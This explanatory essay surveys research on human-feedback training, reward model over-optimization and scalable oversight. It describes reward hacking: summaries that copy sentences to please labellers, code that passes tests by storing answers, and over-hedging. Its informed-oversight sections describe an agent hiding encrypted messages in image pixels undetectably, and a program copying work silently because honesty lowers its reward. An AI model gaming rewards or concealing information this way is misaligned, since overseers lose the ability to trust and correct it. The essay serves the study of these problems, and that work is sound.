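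5,000 human choices were enough to train a language model to continue text in a happy or descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 choices were no better, and it made no difference whether people labelled everything before training or kept labelling during it. Labellers also preferred the model trained for happiness 77% of the time over one trained with an existing classifier that separates positive product reviews from negative ones.

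Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles needed far more labels. The researchers collected up to 60,000 choices per dataset while the model trained, so that people judged what it was currently writing. The labelling rate fell steadily to zero, and three quarters of the choices made during training came in the first half of the run. About two times in three, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained on 60,000 choices collected beforehand. It was less clear that more labels helped, since on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the researchers attributed to noise.

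The labellers also preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy, using whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. But they had told the labellers to penalize inaccuracy, not copying, and a labeller can work quickly by mainly looking for copied sentences.

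"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that two of its researchers picked the same summary about 60% of the time, when chance would give 25%, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. Another 60,000 choices from the same labellers would probably have reinforced their way of judging summaries. Labelling during training also made bad labels harder to catch, because a careless worker's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed them. The paper recommends collecting labels in batches instead.

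"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes an accident in which the labels were fine but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model was supposed to learn to write happy text. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, it quickly learned to write only those. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training.

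### Batches of comparisons with closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between labellers and researchers. They hired labellers, paid by the hour, through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. Before reading the original post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then read the post and chose between two summaries. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models on everything collected so far. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

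The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labour. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, compared with three to five seconds for the clips used in 2017. At three hours per comparison, the dataset would have taken 97 person-years.

The method worked much better this time. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

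The researchers also trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to measure the effect of extra labels. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of the reward model's predictions by about 1.1 percentage points, so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000, which account for seven eighths of the labels, added roughly 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

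In this study, careful labelling didn't work better than collecting more labels. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Removing less reliable labels generally made the reward model worse. This seems to conflict with Christiano's preference for a few thorough evaluations over many hasty ones, but the effect of labelling errors depends on whether labellers share them. Different mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a shared bias, such as a preference for copied sentences, does not.

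### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to a wide range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, chosen partly by a screening test, first wrote about 13,000 example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked responses to 33,207 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers.

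For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons, though the contractor reads only nine texts. The dataset's 33,207 rankings therefore contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. But pairs from the same ranking are strongly related, and a reward model that treated them as separate examples overfitted, meaning it learned the quirks of its training data. The researchers had to treat each ranking as one example, so the number of rankings is a fairer measure of how much feedback they used.

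InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 units of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. By that measure, it met Christiano's goal of making aligned systems nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

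The labels recorded one group's quick judgements under specific instructions. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The contractors also couldn't see who had sent a request or why. Still, the reward model learned more than the tastes of individual contractors. It correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were not used in training, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used.

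| Project | Human judgements | Responses judged | When people labelled | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices of the best of four | up to 20,000 | before training | 2 million |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | up to 60,000 choices of the best of four | up to 240,000 | before and during training | 2 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 choices between two | up to 130,000 | in batches | 1 million |
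| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings of four to nine | 133,000 to 299,000 | mostly before reinforcement learning | 256,000 |

Ziegler and colleagues counted repeated and test questions but not the questions they used to screen labellers, so the real effort was somewhat greater.

In the 2017 Atari experiments, people judged about half a per cent of the agent's experience. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked at least half as many responses as the model wrote during reinforcement learning, and possibly more, so the feedback was not sparse in the 2016 sense of covering only a small fraction of the model's experience. The total was manageable mainly because reinforcement learning was so short, which was possible because the model could already write.

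### What pretraining does for the reward model

Language models learn to write by *pretraining*, in which they predict the next word across an enormous amount of ordinary text. To make a reward model, engineers take such a model, remove the last layer, which predicts words, and attach a new one that outputs a single number. Let φ(x, y) be the list of numbers with which the network represents prompt x and response y. In the GPT-2 version, that list has 1,280 entries. The reward model starts out as

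r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where w is a list of 1,280 random weights. Training on human choices adjusts w and, more gently, the rest of the network. Only the new weights have to start from nothing. If some combination of entries already tracks whether a passage is cheerful, a few thousand choices are enough to find it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this as the reason that the style tasks needed so few labels, since earlier work had shown that pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

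Pretraining plays the role that Christiano gave to unlabelled episodes. It supplies structure, and the labels show which parts of that structure people care about. The models that Stiennon and colleagues used had processed 200 to 300 billion words and word fragments in pretraining. All their comparisons, including the Reddit posts, contain at most about 40 million, or 0.02% as much. In 2018, Leike and his coauthors hoped for something like this when they suggested that an agent might already have the concepts a user wants to refer to.

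InstructGPT offers some evidence of generalization to inputs that were rare in training. More than 96% of its training data was in English and very little was code, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. The researchers showed this with selected examples but did not measure it, and they noted that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

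Pretraining text is only partly comparable to unlabelled episodes. In Christiano's setting, the unlabelled episodes are the agent's own attempts, so they contain whatever new behavior it has picked up. Pretraining text is other people's writing, so it can't contain a strange kind of response that the model discovers only later, while being trained for high reward. The actual unlabelled episodes in these projects are the responses the model writes during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores them but learns nothing from them unless people label some.

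Ziegler and colleagues tried to let the reward model benefit from the policy's training by having the two share one network. This didn't work because the policy trained on two million episodes while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, and the reward model overfitted. They also proposed having a program choose which of the policy's responses would be most useful to label. Earlier experiments give mixed support for this idea. In the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, choosing clips by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

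Most of the responses that InstructGPT's contractors ranked came from models trained only to imitate examples, so they weren't a random sample of the finished model's decisions. Christiano's argument about averages therefore doesn't apply, and the labels don't give a fair estimate of how that model behaves.

Pretraining can also make it easy for a reward model to learn to reward the wrong quality, because a network that can represent "accurate" can also represent "long" and "cautious", and the labels may not separate them. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on questions with a plain answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin,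 it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility.

### When a higher score means a worse response

All three projects kept the model from wandering too far from its starting point. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

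where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02. A response that had become a million times more likely lost 0.02 × 13.8, or about 0.28. The average of the logarithm over the model's responses is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

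Stiennon and colleagues tested weaker penalties by training several models against an early reward model and having people compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it rated higher were the ones people liked less, an effect called *over-optimization*.

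Measuring reward model overoptimization in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their "gold" reward model was the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response marked as preferred, and the researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

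One of their two ways to optimize was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are now constants fitted to each reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d).

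If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives a d of 3.16 and a gold score of only 0.66, although the small reward model scores these responses higher. These constants are illustrative, but the shape of the curve is based on experimental data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

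They worked out why ordinary noise can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the predicted reward is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true quality 1 above average. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so optimizing against such a reward model would improve quality by less than the score suggests, but wouldn't lower it. Since the gold score did fall, either the errors follow a different distribution or the optimization reaches responses that the reward model systematically misjudges.

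With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, larger datasets of comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold judge's choices little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect.

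Larger reward models didn't need many fewer labels to pass this threshold, which counts against the idea that better pretraining reduces the need for labels. Gao and colleagues warned that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their setup. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. That slightly eases Christiano's worry that techniques will fail as agents improve, though a fivefold difference in size is a small test.

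Because the gold judge was itself a reward model, the experiment measures how far a small reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's. If InstructGPT's reward model overrates hedging, the gold score rewards hedging too, and the experiment can't detect the mistake. The labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The human judgements that Stiennon and colleagues collected show the same rise and fall, so the pattern isn't an artefact of the gold judge, though the exact figures may be.

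Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and falls in the same way for these methods. It uses the choices of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as a stand-in for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for the length of responses did not prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

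Christiano had asked how researchers could predict the minimum number of labels they would need. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the size of the reward model, but they found no equally clean rule for the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls their study its closest empirical predecessor, points out this gap, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. For now, a company has to choose its label budget by trial and error or buy labels until the model stops improving.

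### Feedback from models and from programs

Another way to save human effort is to have a language model compare the responses. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used this method in place of human labels for harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model chose which of two responses better fitted a given principle. A reward model then learned from these choices as it would from a person's. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

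The researchers used written principles partly for speed. Suppose a company wants its assistant to explain its objections to a request instead of giving an evasive answer. If it relies on human feedback, it may need a new set of comparisons, and 60,000 of them at two minutes each take 2,000 hours. With written principles, it can edit a sentence and have the model label everything again. Anyone can also read the principles, which is easier than working out the overall effect of tens of thousands of separate choices.

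In Christiano's terms, though, the AI judge is a cheap signal. It can label every episode, but its mistakes enter the reward unless someone uses human labels to correct for them, as Xia and colleagues did in 2026. An AI judge may also share blind spots with the model it judges if both learned from similar text, and more AI labels won't reveal them.

It has also become harder to tell how much human judgement goes into training a model. OpenAI published the label counts for all three of its early projects, but its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update didn't report how much users' ratings had contributed.

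For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. Each episode then gets a reward with no human label, as in chess. People still have to write the problems and the tests, and passing the tests is also a proxy for correctness. For example, code meant to sort lists can pass five tests by storing the five correct answers.

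Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but its scores often disagree with human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their better models. Optimizing for ROUGE also stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than optimizing for a learned reward.

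Programs can check only certain kinds of work. Of the customer requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about 18% were for classification or question answering, where automatic scoring tends to work. About 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements.

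## Does rationing labels help when the evaluator cannot judge the work?

A person may be wrong about the work however long they look at it. The sections above rest on the assumption that a person who takes long enough will reach the right verdict. Under that assumption, the only problem with careful evaluations is the time they take, so giving fewer of them is a sensible response.

Random sampling copes well with slow evaluations but does nothing about wrong ones. Suppose a system fails on 20% of its decisions and its reviewers recognise only half of the failures. Their labels will put the failure rate at about 10%. An estimate from 100 labels will typically fall within 3 percentage points of that figure, and one from 10,000 labels within 0.3 points, so extra labels only make everybody surer of the wrong number. If b is the reviewers' average error and σ is the spread of their individual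 labels, the typical error of an estimate from n labels is

√(b² + σ²/n),

and no value of n removes b. Training then makes b larger, because it rewards the failures that reviewers miss.

Rationing can still help indirectly, because people who evaluate fewer cases can spend longer on each one, and for some work that produces better judgements. Davey gave the example of an amateur chess player who could not judge a stronger player's move in a few minutes, but in a few hours could consider every alternative and come to understand it. Davey adds that someone judging a computer that is mastering chess might criticise a move and find out later that the computer was right. How much the extra time helps therefore depends on how far the player is ahead of the judge.

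### When the overseer is smarter and still can't tell

Christiano recognised this problem early. His grant summary for counterfactual oversight mentioned domains too complex for a person to reason about unaided, and Open Philanthropy (2017) dates the programme's call for proposals to the first half of 2015. By March 2016 he had also written about "adequate oversight" and "the informed oversight problem". *Informed oversight* by Jessica Taylor (jessicat, 2016), a LessWrong reference page last edited on 24 March 2016, links to his writing on both.

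The page describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces some work y, and B gives it a reward B(y). B cares about the value of the work, U(y). Errors in B's ratings do no harm as long as A can't tell which ratings are too high. A's best guess of its reward for any piece of work then equals its best guess of the work's value, so A does best by producing the most valuable work it can.

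The overseer, B, can meet this condition if it has all the information that the weaker agent, A, has. Being smarter than A isn't enough, because A "may think thoughts B does not" while choosing what to produce, and so can know more than B about that piece of work.

In one of jessicat's examples, A has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and B wants that part to fit some complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few rows. B can solve Sudoku too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match A's rows, so it can't tell whether those rows belong to a real solution.

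In another example, A draws pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no secret messages in them. A could hide a message in the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness, where changes are invisible. In a picture without a message, those digits are random. Taylor and colleagues added that if A encrypts the message so that only an outsider can read it, the digits look just as random to B. B must then give both kinds of picture the same reward, no matter how clever B is or how long it spends on each.

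The Sudoku problem is easy to fix because A could give B the rest of the grid to check. Christiano's suggestion that a system submit a report along with its work relies on this kind of evidence. A has no comparable evidence to show that the cat pictures contain no message. B could require A to generate its random digits in a way B can verify, but jessicat doubted that this would help with very different problems. B could also read A's reasoning, but this would provide the missing information only if B understood how A thinks, and jessicat hoped for a solution that assumed less.

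Even where useful evidence exists, an agent needs a reason to provide it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers rewarding an agent for the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative its explanation is. It notes that this can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a program that writes novels earns 0.9 for a copied novel if the reader doesn't notice, 0 if the reader does, and 0.6 for an original one, and an informative explanation adds 0.2. Copying silently earns 0.9, copying and admitting it earns 0.2, and writing an original novel with an honest explanation earns 0.8, so the program copies silently. Raising the bonus to 0.4 would make the honest original worth 1.0, more than the silent copy, as long as the silent copy earns none of the bonus. But to withhold the bonus, somebody has to notice that the explanation left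 something out, and the explanation was meant to reveal what the overseer could not notice.

### Getting help from a weaker system

Christiano's main answer was to give the human evaluator better help. In the October 2016 interview with Davey, he proposed that people use System 1, a less intelligent machine that could get through a lot of information quickly, to do most of the work of evaluating a more capable machine, System 2. People would then use System 2 to help them train System 3, and so on, contributing less at each stage until in effect one machine was evaluating another. Christiano worried that such machines might drift from human values, and compared them to a large organisation whose work is too complex for any one person to understand and which may end up pursuing goals that people wouldn't like.

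Two years later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published a tested version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In their method, *iterated amplification*, an expert H receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of an agent X, and combines the answers. X then learns to predict the answers H reaches with this help. Once X has improved, H and the copies can answer harder questions together, and X learns from those answers too.

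One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and finding out how each design performs would take ten years. But H could ask one copy of X to estimate the construction costs, another to forecast how many people would use each route, and another to look for risks. Each of these questions can be split further. H also has to weigh a cheaper system against better service, so X would learn the expert's values along with the facts.

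At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the questions a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for simple questions, which lets H answer slightly harder ones.

This would still take far too much of H's time if X needed millions of examples, because H makes several decisions for each question. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained another model, H′, to imitate H's decisions about how to split questions and combine answers. H′ produced X's training data, and H supplied only a sample of decisions for H′ to learn from. H kept supplying them throughout training because X's answers kept changing, and H′ had to predict how H would respond to the new ones. H′ has the same role as the predictor in counterfactual oversight, but it predicts how H organises the work, which should be simpler than the work itself.

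The experiments covered five kinds of puzzle. In one, a fixed shuffle moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and X has to work out where an item will be after, say, 40 shuffles. H asks X where the item will be after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position will be after another 20. X learns the answers for 20 shuffles from those for 10, and so on down to a single shuffle, which it can look up.

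Iterated amplification solved all five kinds of puzzle with 6,000 to 24,000 consultations of H, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At ten minutes each, 24,000 consultations would take 4,000 hours, or two person-years, and ten million correct answers would take more than 800 person-years. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

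However, H was a short program that always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn efficiently how they do it. They expected real tasks to require many more consultations. The puzzles also had answers that a program could check, which made the experiments possible, but the hard cases lack such answers.

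The approach assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues defended this assumption by comparison with human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. But there has to be some improvement at every stage, and errors in the smaller answers carry over into the larger ones. The researchers saw a slight loss of accuracy for this reason in the shuffling puzzle.

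Amplification also avoids the informed oversight problem only while X imitates the answers of H and its helpers. For many important uses, Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward from H and the helpers and then train X to maximize it, much as recursive reward modeling does. H and the helpers would then have to judge work that X had produced by its own methods. If X had found something along the way that they had missed, they would be in the same position as B with the Sudoku rows.

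### How scalable oversight changed its meaning

In 2016 "scalable oversight" meant the problem of evaluations that take too much time or money to make often, and "informed oversight" meant the problem of work that is hard to judge. By 2022 "scalable oversight" covered the problem of hard-to-judge work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the idea, but in that paper's example people could recognise a lost phone at least as well as the robot could, and only lacked the time to answer all its questions.

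If nobody can judge the work, an experiment can't show whether a method of judging it succeeded. Bowman and colleagues adopted a solution that Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check how well they did only after that. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

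In their own test, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and the rest were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own.

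These numbers come from eight people and 100 questions per task. The researchers started with ten people but excluded one from each task who did far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). Those two had also beaten the model's best result. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about people who know less than the model, but the gains therefore apply only to such people. The model also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the result provides little evidence about the deceptive systems that Bowman and colleagues had in mind.

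The story questions are closer to the problem of 2016. Any fluent reader with a college education should be able to answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues made them difficult by allowing only five minutes. Their participants lacked time, as in Christiano's party planning example, and the model saved them some. Only the exam questions, which draw on knowledge that most people don't have, test what happens when the evaluator isn't competent.

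Many real tasks combine both problems. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and a model writes it. A user with no programming experience can't verify the code and may not be able to say exactly what they want. A programmer could review it, but reviewing a large program takes a lot of time as well as skill. The goal is for non-experts to steer the model nearly as well as experts would.

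Mallen and Belrose (2024) reunited the two meanings of scalable oversight in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They described the field as covering domains where human judgement is "unreliable or expensive", then deliberately returned to the 2016 definition, in which the aim is to reduce the cost of good supervision. They could then ask whether people with a limited budget should buy many unreliable labels or a few reliable ones.

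### Learning from a supervisor who knows less

Unreliable labels can still be useful, because a model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. The small model labelled examples, many of them wrongly, and a larger model trained on those labels often became more accurate than the small one.

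*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a supervisor that is right 70% of the time could train a student model that is right 60% of the time to be right 75% of the time. This makes sense if the two know different things. Suppose that on 100 questions both are right about 45, only the supervisor is right about 25, and only the student is right about 15. Together they know 85 answers, so the student can reach 75 by keeping the 45 and getting 30 of the other 40 right. But if the student was right only on questions that the supervisor also got right, they know only 70 answers between them, and the student has no independent knowledge with which to overrule its supervisor.

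A strong model can avoid repeating a weak supervisor's mistakes if pretraining has already taught it to do better and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It is less likely to avoid mistakes that follow a pattern, because it can learn the pattern. The labellers who judged summaries for Ziegler and colleagues consistently rewarded copied sentences, and the model learned to copy.

Several weak supervisors should help for the same reason, if their mistakes differ. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines the outputs of several small models at each word or word fragment to produce better training data for a larger model. It reports significant improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

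### Many rough labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose used questions about everyday situations and reading passages, turned into yes-or-no judgements so that guessing would be right half the time. A correct label cost one unit of an imaginary currency, and a weak label, produced by a language model with half a billion parameters, cost a tenth of a unit. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. For each budget, they looked for the mixture that gave the highest accuracy. They also tried adding two example questions and their weak labels to each question.

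| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Share of weak labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Each correct label cost as much as ten weak ones. With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the model can learn much more from 650 weak labels than from 65 correct ones. With a large budget, weak labels were a waste. In between, it was best to buy both. At 257 units, nine in ten labels in the best mix were weak, but about half the budget still went to correct labels.

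For party plans, a correct label would be a three-hour evaluation and a weak one an 18-minute check. A budget of 65 units would then be about 195 hours of work, and 1,025 units would be about 3,075 hours, enough to evaluate roughly 1,000 plans out of a million. At the larger budget, 30% of the labels in the best mixture were weak, but they took only about 4% of the budget. If these results carried over to party plans, a company with the budget for a thousand careful evaluations should spend nearly all of it on those evaluations. Quick checks would be worth a large share of the budget only if it covered no more than a few hundred careful evaluations.

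Some of the more elaborate methods helped little. Mallen and Belrose tried active learning, buying correct labels for the examples that the model was least sure about after training on the weak ones. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at 257 units and made no difference at the other budgets. They also tried a technique based on the model's confidence in its own answers, which Burns and colleagues had used to improve learning from weak labels, but it gave no improvement. The two example questions helped most, raising accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct.

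The experiment probably understates the cost of weak labels. The small model that produced them had first trained on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, nearly twice as many as the largest budget could buy. Mallen and Belrose assumed a price for its labels because the model represented any cheap and fairly accurate labeller, and they found much the same pattern at other prices. But a company that had to train its own cheap labeller would first need the 8,000 correct labels.

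The questions in this study also stayed the same throughout, so the weak labels had a fixed level of accuracy. An agent's work changes as it trains, so a mixture of labels that worked well here might work worse for an agent. Training on weak labels first and correct ones later doesn't guarantee that the targets are correct on average, as Christiano's February 2016 method does.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions of the kind Bowman and colleagues used, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably elicited the eight-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose called this weak evidence, since OpenAI may have prepared that model in ways that made such questions especially easy.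 If the trend is real, the time it takes to label should matter less as models improve, at least for tasks the model can already do. Ten labels at three hours each would take only 30 hours. But all ten have to be correct, which an answer key ensured for the exam questions.
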